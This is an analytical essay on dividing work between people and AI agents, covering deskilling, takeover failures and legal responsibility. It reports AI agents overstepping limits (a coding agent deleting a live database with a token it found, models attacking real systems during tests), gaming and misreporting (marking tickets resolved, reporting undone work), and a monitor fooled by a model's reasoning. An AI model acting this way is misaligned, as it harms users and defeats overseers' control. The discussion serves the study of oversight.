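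England has begun a three-year, £10 million trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening that is due to involve nearly 700,000 women (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It will soon provide more than enough cases to compare people and AI working together with either working alone. It would be especially useful if the researchers also recorded which women the software would have recalled by itself, and checked those decisions against cancers diagnosed later.

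To measure control, the experiment would have to include a failure. Researchers could make the agent perform worse partway through without telling participants, using only cases where nobody could be hurt. They could then record how soon the people in each arrangement noticed and whether they could stop the agent and carry on without it. If a divided team made the fewest errors and caught the fault quickly, there would be little reason to have a person approve every case. If only the approvers caught it, the organisation would have to decide how many everyday errors to accept for that protection.

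## Can people take back a role they have given up?

An office that hands its cases to an AI agent may still count on its staff to take over if the agent fails. The staff would have to notice the failure, work out what the agent was doing, and still be able to decide cases themselves. Someone who last decided a case three years ago may no longer be able to do so, even though they keep the formal authority.

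### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains that designers of industrial plants who think of operators as unreliable automate as much as they can. The operators get the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

People who give up a role lose the routine practice that kept them good at it. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with very few actions. One who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct, and can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsiness. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Since operators take over only when something is wrong, they face harder work than usual with weaker skills.

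People who have given up a role also lack an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act before they understand what is happening.

Monitoring doesn't solve this problem. Even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a fault, as in the example of the leaking coolant. Finally, if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator "has been given an impossible task", as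 Bainbridge wrote, because they have no good way to check those decisions.

The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. Bainbridge also warned that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Unlike a 1983 control system, today's AI agents can write a summary of what they were doing for whoever takes over. This helps, but the summary may be unreliable because it comes from the system that has just failed.

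### Performance after a failure

Experiments give Bainbridge some support. In a 1995 study of a navigation task, people who had relied on an expert system were slower to decide after it failed, and the delay was associated with poorer awareness of the situation. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment in which 30 people performed a dynamic control task with several failures. They recovered less well when the computer had been carrying out the actions for them.

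The 2014 review that Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined combined such results from 18 experiments. It ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the machine did, then correlated the ranks with people's performance and awareness of the situation. More automation went with better routine performance (a correlation of +0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), worse performance when people had to resume the task by hand (−0.34), and less awareness of the situation (−0.29). The harm seemed most likely once the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. These correlations show how consistently the results pointed one way, but we can learn little from them about how much worse people did.

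It is doubtful that these findings apply to skilled work. Of the four experiments that included anyone other than students, only one measured how well people resumed the main task, and it found no significant effect among air traffic controllers. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the pattern may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours. Their own test of nuclear operators doesn't show whether it holds for skilled work, because they reported no measure of how well the operators resumed the work by hand.

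### Air France 447 and the Tempe crash

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers dropped the protection that normally keeps pilots from stalling the aircraft. The captain was resting. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

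In their 2012 final report, French investigators found that neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable speed readings there. They may never have had the skill they needed, so calling the accident a case of lost skill goes too far. The stall warning also misled them, because it stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and kept control.

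In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, the operator of an Uber test car had only seconds to take back control. The car was driving itself at night, with the operator alone on board to watch the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit and killed her. The operator had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

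The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. But Uber had also weakened its safeguards by cutting the crew from two people to one and disabling the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The board criticised the company for doing too little about operators who stop paying attention because the automation usually works.

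The Air France pilots were paying attention and had minutes to act, but they did not understand what was happening, so more practice might have saved the aircraft. It would have done little for the Uber operator in Tempe, who knew how to brake but wasn't watching. A second operator or automatic braking would have been more useful there.

### Colonoscopies with and without AI

Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and those who find them in a larger share of patients prevent more cancers. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks possible growths on the screen. The software ran only on some days, so the researchers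 could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after it was installed.

In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on the days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The estimated drop was 6 percentage points, but it could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 10.5. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

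There are good reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas they found per patient did not change. Even when the doctors used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the earlier rate. Since the software should not make detection worse, some of the fall may have come from a change in the patients.

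Sánchez's review of AI in clinical reasoning found no other direct evidence of lost skill, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the Polish result a "contested first signal". In a published reply to critics, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

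| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients and doctors, the inexperienced group did about as well after AI use ended as before it began. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether.

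Another explanation is that the AI never helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may have had little reason to rely on it. The trial was also too small to rule out a loss like the Polish one, since its results for experienced doctors are consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Together, the two studies do not settle whether AI makes experienced doctors worse at working without it. They give a hospital no reason to remove the software, but a hospital that expects its doctors to manage without it should measure how well they do so.

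### Skills that never form

Someone who learns a job with AI may never acquire the skill to take it back. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial with 52 developers in which AI help lowered understanding of code. All of them knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them, chosen at random, had access to a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

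The group with the chatbot scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (about 0.74 standard deviations) than the group without it, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most to check an AI's work. The group without the chatbot had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone.

Quiz scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the chatbot. The four who had it write everything took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. The seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so better learners may have been the ones who asked about concepts. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and we can infer little about years in a job from an hour with an unfamiliar library. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger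 with agents, which require less thought from the user than a chatbot does.

Larger experiments had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments in which 1,222 people did arithmetic and reading tasks. After 10 to 15 minutes with AI, those who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. This may be partly because they were annoyed at losing a tool they had just been given, an effect that would wear off.

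Managers can easily miss such effects because they see only the assisted work. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI, then alone again. Those who had used AI got 0.22 more correct answers a minute with it than they did later alone, when they averaged 3.42.

### Counting retained skill as a result

In *The generative paradox*, Trifonov and Levit (2026) propose counting the skill people keep as an outcome of dividing the work, alongside the quality of the work, an approach they call developmental function allocation. A designer using it would ask which ability the work is supposed to develop, whether the person or the AI does the reasoning that develops it, and what the person can do when the AI is unavailable.

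Suppose an AI repairs a crashed website faster than engineers would. Under any method of allocation, that speed is a reason to give the AI the role. But if engineers never work out why the site crashed, they get no practice at diagnosis. Trifonov and Levit would have the company decide in advance whether diagnosis is a skill it needs to keep. If it is, an engineer would propose a cause before seeing the AI's answer, and the company would later test whether the engineer could recover from a related failure without the AI. In a serious outage, the AI could still act before the engineer proposed a cause.

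They also suggest thinking of an organisation's expertise as a stock that grows with practice and shrinks with disuse and departures. A hospital group might have 20 doctors who can work well without AI, lose 10% of them each year and train two replacements, so the number stays at 20. If trainees start to rely on AI and only one every two years learns to work without it, the number falls to about 14 after five years and 10 after ten, though results with AI might look excellent the whole time.

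This is a position paper, and Trifonov and Levit have not tested the proposal. They also don't say how much work an organisation should sacrifice today to keep a skill for later. Still, their proposal corrects a weakness in assigning roles by ability, which doesn't account for how the role will change the person.

### Skills worth losing

People have long let skills go when a tool made them unnecessary, and usually they were right to. Few accountants need to do long division by hand. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study. If software reliably spots growths, doctors can give more attention to exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do about what they find. It might then be acceptable for them to become worse at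 spotting growths without the software.

Keeping every old skill would also be expensive, and some patients would get worse care if doctors worked without a tool that helps them. The reply holds for most skills, but not for those that people still depend on as a backup. It is most likely to fail under three conditions.

- Failures are rare, so the job itself gives people no practice.
- There is little warning, so they can't relearn the work or call in someone who knows it.
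- No second machine can take over, and stopping isn't safe.

An aircraft over the ocean at night meets all three conditions. Nolla's prescribing app meets perhaps only the first, because a patient with acne can wait for a dermatologist if the app fails. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015 over fears of attacks on satellite positioning. It could do this because it had time and other people still knew how to navigate that way.

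Bainbridge's advice depends mainly on how much time there is.

| If the process fails | What to arrange |
|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | An automatic shutdown |
| It can safely wait several minutes | A person who works out what happened and then acts |
| Someone must act sooner than that | Responses drilled on a realistic simulator until they are automatic, to buy time |
| It becomes dangerous within seconds | A reliable automatic response, or no such system if a failure would be unacceptable |

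By this standard, the operator in Tempe was a poor last line of defence for a car that could need braking within seconds.

### Keeping people in practice

The obvious remedy is for people to do the work themselves regularly. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator training where that is impractical. For colonoscopy, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar proposal for people who oversee AI agents.

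The cost of practice can be easy to justify. Suppose a system fails once in ten years, a botched takeover costs £5 million, and practice raises the chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 80%. Practice is then worth up to £150,000 a year (0.1 × 0.3 × £5 million), but it is hard to know whether it would raise the chance that much.

Aviation has the most experience with people taking back a role, and its evidence is mixed. In a 2016 simulator study, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found that airline pilots with more recent practice flew more precisely by hand, but they compared existing groups of pilots rather than assigning practice at random. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' handling of the controls was mostly intact, even when they said they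 seldom practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. If this is typical, pilots who fly by hand for ten minutes in good weather are practising the skill that fades least.

Changing how the AI helps may preserve people's skills with fewer drawbacks than taking the AI away. Trifonov and Levit cite a field experiment in which unrestricted AI help during mathematics practice lowered students' scores when they later worked without it. A version with safeguards designed with teachers' input avoided most of the loss. This is encouraging for people learning a subject, but nobody has shown that such safeguards keep experienced staff ready for a rare emergency.

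People can't practise handling a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended training them in general strategies for solving problems. Practice also can't make up for staff an organisation has let go. If an agent does the work of 50 people and the company keeps five of them, those five may all be well practised and still fall far behind on the first day without the agent.

### A trial of taking over

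A trial could randomly assign colonoscopists to work for a year with AI every day, with AI on four days out of five, or without it. All would then work without it for several weeks. Detecting a fall from 28% to 22% at 5% significance and 80% power would take about 815 colonoscopies in each group if every procedure were independent. But procedures by the same doctor tend to have similar results, so the trial would need more. If differences between doctors account for 2% of the variation, each group would need about 25 doctors doing 100 procedures each.

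The researchers should record adenomas, the time spent looking and the mix of patients, and report results for each week after the AI is switched off. They should also include trainees and follow them for longer, because a year is too short to show what happens when a whole generation learns with AI.

Studies of colonoscopy can't show how well people take over suddenly, because a doctor whose software stops can carry on looking. To test that, researchers would need simulators in which an agent fails without warning partway through a job, such as restoring a crashed computer network. They could randomly vary how often people had practised and whether they had practised routine work or unfamiliar faults, then measure how long people took to notice the failure, whether they made things worse, and how long they took to get the system running again. If people recovered their skill after a few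 days without AI, an organisation could safely plan to withdraw it, but couldn't count on them in an emergency that lasted four minutes.

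## Do AI agents keep to the roles they are given?

People may need to take a role back from an agent that does the work badly or has started doing things outside the role. Every way of dividing work depends on agents mostly staying within their roles. If an agent drafts refunds for a manager to approve but can also send the money itself, the manager's approval provides very little protection.

Agents leave their roles mainly because someone specified the role badly, the agent had access the role didn't need, or the agent crossed a limit it had enough information to recognise. Most real incidents involve more than one of these causes. The right fix depends on the cause, because clearer instructions won't restrain an agent that disregards instructions, and a better-behaved model can still go wrong if nobody tells it what the job is.

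### Roles that someone specified badly

A Reddit user described an AI agent that handled customer support tickets. The company measured it by how quickly it resolved tickets, a target it could meet without helping customers. The agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. Tighter access would not have helped, because the agent's job required permission to close tickets.

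In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected this account and thousands of others. They used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. They left out complaints that an agent lacked the ability to do something. They found 6,623 failures and sorted them into 23 types and seven groups.

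| Group | Typical failure | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | Running on without making progress | 29.0% |
| Adherence | Ignoring an instruction or departing from an approved plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Reporting work it never did | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundaries | Doing work outside the task, or taking a serious step without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norms | Flattering the user or sounding too certain | 6.8% |
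| Exposure of information | Revealing data to people who shouldn't see it | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | Passing a check without achieving its purpose | 1.9% |

These groups describe what users saw, which doesn't always reveal the cause. One user wanted only advice from an agent but found it rewriting the document. This was bad conduct if the user had told the agent to leave the text alone, and bad specification otherwise.

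The shares are also a poor guide to how common each failure is. Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users, who were no more likely to have experienced the types that came up most often on Reddit than the others. The users expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). Only 5 of the 17 who rated agents bypassing security controls said they had experienced it, but others may have experienced it without noticing. An employer who relies on staff complaints will probably hear a lot about flattery and little about bypassed controls.

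### Access the role didn't need

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found that some login details didn't match. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Nine seconds later the live database was gone, apparently along with its backups.

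Jer Crane, who founded PocketOS, had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing it could also delete data. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to the provider's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

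Crane writes that every Railway token had unlimited permissions. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already get tokens limited to one project or environment, but accepts that Railway didn't make it obvious which to choose. Either way, a token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent decided to do.

The agent's conduct was also at fault. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed and had broken its rules. Crane calls this a confession, but the agent wrote it after the event, and it may not describe what caused the deletion. The rule the agent quoted referred to git, a tool for managing versions of code, which left some doubt about whether the rule also covered storage.

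### Limits that agents passed

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four occurred during security tests built by the same outside company. The models were tasked with breaking into a fictional target, and their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet.

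The first failures were in the models' instructions and access. None of the instructions listed which systems the models could attack, and the models were connected to the internet by mistake. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept referring to their surroundings as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were also misaligned. They interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they pursued the task even when this could cause harm, which it calls recklessness. Anthropic examined their training and could not find a single root cause.

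The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reran the model from points in the original record, editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies, shown the same evidence without the earlier history, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model therefore had enough information to recognise the limit, although Anthropic now accepts that it should not have made strong claims about what its models believed.

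Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its failure therefore came partly from how the task was specified, though it never checked its assumption.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so a configuration mistake can't explain what happened.

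Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of its own that were as severe. But in most of those transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything, and an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents.

### Teams of agents

Companies also divide work among several agents, each with a narrower role. This might improve the agents' conduct, since they can check each other. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic with 12 simulated tasks.

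In ten of the tasks, a team of AI consultants wrote a business proposal. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies, so each had a profitable but harmful solution. In the other two, a team wrote software. One program had to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views. The other had to select which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

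With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals than a single agent but worse on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report that the single agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers and suggested financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas, offering them loans that refinanced automatically, and minimising regulators' scrutiny. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

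A language model graded the proposals' ethics against the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude, which is a narrow measure. But human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also scored the teams lower than single agents, at 0.38 compared with 0.72. Single agents' more frequent refusals accounted for only about 22% of the gap.

Shen and colleagues offer two explanations from reading the transcripts. A manager agent split each job into pieces, and agents working on a narrow piece, such as a financial projection, tended to ignore constraints that their instructions didn't repeat. The agents also failed to correct each other. When some consultants raised ethical concerns by email, others ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to those who had raised them. In one software run, an agent that had built a balanced way to rank articles approved a colleague's plan to promote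 misinformation. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has varied task splitting alone to test whether it causes the problem.

A newer model, Opus 4.5, nearly removed the gap in most of the tasks.

| Task | Effect of using a team on the ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Same effect, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten business proposals | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 |

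OpenAI's models showed no consistent difference in ethics scores between working alone and working in teams, although GPT-4.1 scored low in both. Dividing work among agents therefore doesn't always make their conduct worse. But a company can't assume that a team will behave as well as its members do alone, so it needs to test the team as a whole.

### Designing roles for agents that may leave them

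Narrow permissions are the most dependable protection because they work whatever causes an agent to overstep. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should pass on only the access a piece of work requires, and the same rule would have suited PocketOS's token. Software can enforce such limits without anyone having to approve each step. The limits will sometimes leave an agent stuck and in need of help, but the users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues rated unnecessary requests for permission at only 1.9 out of 5 for seriousness, compared with 4.2 for bypassing security controls.

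Permissions can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs, as the support agent did when it closed tickets too early. Designers can limit the damage by making actions reversible. Railway used to give customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but not one that a program requested directly. It now allows 48 hours for both. Companies should therefore check that actions can be undone through every route open to an agent, including routes that people seldom use. Even then, somebody has to notice the mistake within 48 hours, and nobody can take back private data that an agent has sent to a stranger.

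Having a separate checker for an agent's work helps only if the checker has independent evidence. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that read the models' reasoning after the event. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. Monitors that examined and blocked actions as they happened reliably caught the same behaviour. The case of the AI consultants shows that a checker also needs to know the purpose of the whole job and have the authority to stop it, since their colleagues could ignore an email.

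An agent can also gain authority as it builds a record of good conduct. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that software could infer an agent's limits from the actions its user has approved or stopped. Users would not have to write long lists of rules, but the software could infer very little from someone who approves nearly everything.

A clean record also has to be long to be good evidence that an agent keeps to its role. If an agent completes 3,000 jobs without overstepping, it could still overstep in as many as one job in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). Only jobs that gave it an opportunity to overstep should count, because an agent's record can't show what it would do with a spare access token if it has never come across one. The count should start again when the developer replaces the model. Few companies are likely to wait that long if their competitors are already giving agents wider roles.

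### Whether agents are getting better at this

Limited capabilities may be the main reason agents have done little serious harm so far. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or training. They relied on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

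If that is the main reason, the risk will grow as models improve, unless safeguards or conduct improve too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research.

There is some evidence that agents are behaving better. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had generally become less common across its production models.

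However, Anthropic is cautious about applying results from a simulation to real systems. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might have held back if they had thought it was real. But Mythos 5 was attacking real systems when it wrote that its surroundings were simulated. A model that recognises a test might also behave better than it would in real work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own argument that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

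### Decoys in real work

A better test would take place during real work, where there is no simulation for an agent to recognise. Companies could leave decoy access tokens in files that their agents are likely to read. The tokens would open nothing, but would alert the security team if an agent tried to use one. Researchers could randomly vary whether the instructions prohibit using any access the job doesn't require, and whether one agent or a team does the work. If agents tried a decoy in 2% of jobs, detecting a fall to 1% would require about 2,300 jobs in each group (at 5% significance and 80% power).

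Researchers could then grade each attempt on the two scales that METR (2026) uses for incidents, which measure how far the agent knowingly exceeded its user's limits and how deceptive it was. Agents may learn to recognise decoys too, so researchers would have to keep changing the decoys and check whether the agents' reasoning mentions a trap.

If a clear instruction eliminated nearly all the attempts, most of the problem would come from poorly specified roles, and companies could fix much of it by describing roles better. If single agents obeyed the instruction but teams didn't, companies would need to repeat the limits to every agent in a team. If agents kept trying the tokens after reading an instruction not to, no written role would be enough, and companies should give an agent only access whose misuse they could tolerate.

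## Who is responsible, and can law fix the division of roles?

After the PocketOS agent deleted the company's database, the founder who had created the access token, the cloud provider that had issued it, and the developers of the agent and its model could each blame the others.

Lawmakers try to settle such disputes in advance, often by requiring a person to oversee the machine. Such a requirement is fair to that person only if they can control what happens, and it protects everyone else only if they use that control.

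### When nobody has enough control

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn undermine the usual way of assigning responsibility. Normally, an operator who follows a machine's manual is responsible for what the machine does, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes. This is fair because the manual tells the operator what to expect, which gives them control. But nobody can write a complete manual for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold.

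Suppose an adaptive lift keeps an executive waiting for half an hour, and the company loses money because the executive misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay because the lift had changed its own settings to suit the building's traffic. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible. The argument depends more on unpredictability than on learning, so it also applies to a model that stops learning before release but still surprises its developer.

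Having an expert check the machine often won't close this gap. Matthias gives the example of software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check each diagnosis, nobody would need the software. Supervision is also impossible when a machine acts too fast or has information its operator lacks.

The usual reply is that whoever chose to release the machine is responsible. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but doubts that society can do without machines that learn. The responsibility gap hardly matters for the lift, because a law could make the manufacturer or the building's owner pay for the delay regardless of fault, and insurance would spread the cost. But payment alone may not satisfy a patient who received a wrong diagnosis, who may also want someone to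 explain the error and make sure it doesn't happen again.

### Blaming the nearest person

In practice, people often do find someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame for systems they had little control over. Blaming them protects the technology's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by crumpling in a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had to infer how much water was left from a misleading reading. They concluded there was too much and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed human error. The control room's design received less attention, as did the managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

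Rules can build in this kind of blame. Under the aviation rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the takeover then fails, only the pilot can count as having failed, even if few people could have understood the situation in that time.

Rafaela Vasquez was the operator of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Prosecutors had charged her with negligent homicide but brought no criminal charges against Uber. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out without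 a second employee.

The Tempe crash supports Elish's argument only in part. Vasquez could have braked, and safety investigators named her failure to watch the road as the main cause. But they also listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers as contributing causes. Vasquez was convicted of a crime, but the people who decided the size of the crew and how the emergency brakes were set up were not.

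Elish studied public blame rather than legal liability, and she chose cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators take the blame. In one of her own examples, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer rather than the operators. Boeing also took much of the blame for the 737 MAX, and agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge. Elish expects operators to be most exposed just after a well-publicised accident, but investigators had been looking into the Therac-25 for months before the public heard of it.

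### Control without approving every action

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for it.

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** people can trace what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person must understand the system and their own responsibility for it.

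A system can get good results without meeting the tracking condition. For example, software might learn to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It may label every test photograph correctly, but it would call a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that recognised enemy tanks in a similar way might pass its tests and then fire on friendly ones.

Tracing doesn't require the responsible person to be in control at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but is responsible because they chose to drink before driving. Likewise, an engineer can be responsible for a car's behaviour years after designing it.

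Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, and a system whose approver signs everything might still fail both. The definition doesn't specify whose reasons the system should follow, and a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad aims.

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) translates the two conditions into four properties that engineers can design for. The table applies them to the Uber car.

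| Property | What it requires | The car in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| A moral operating domain | People define the situations in which the system may act, including the moral stakes, and it stays within them | Uber tested on public streets, but its software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk |
| Compatible representations | People and the AI have an adequate and consistent picture of the situation and of each other | The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, but alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the impact |
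| Responsibility in proportion to control | Nobody answers for more than they had the ability and authority to control | The operator could brake, but couldn't restore the second crew member or the factory-fitted emergency braking |
| Links to responsible people | What the AI does connects to the actions of people who know they are responsible | The operator knew it was her job to watch the road. Prosecutors charged nobody for the decision to disable the emergency braking |

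The third property would be the most useful to a court. It suggests holding Vasquez responsible for looking away and Uber's managers responsible for making one person's inattention so dangerous, but it includes no method for weighing one against the other. The researchers developed the properties by brainstorming across several disciplines and illustrated them with two scenarios, so it is unclear how much engineers would improve control by following them.

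### Getting a machine to cheat without asking it to

Responsibility is harder to trace when people can profit from a machine's misconduct without ordering it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in which people saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others left the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

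| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By giving the program a rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

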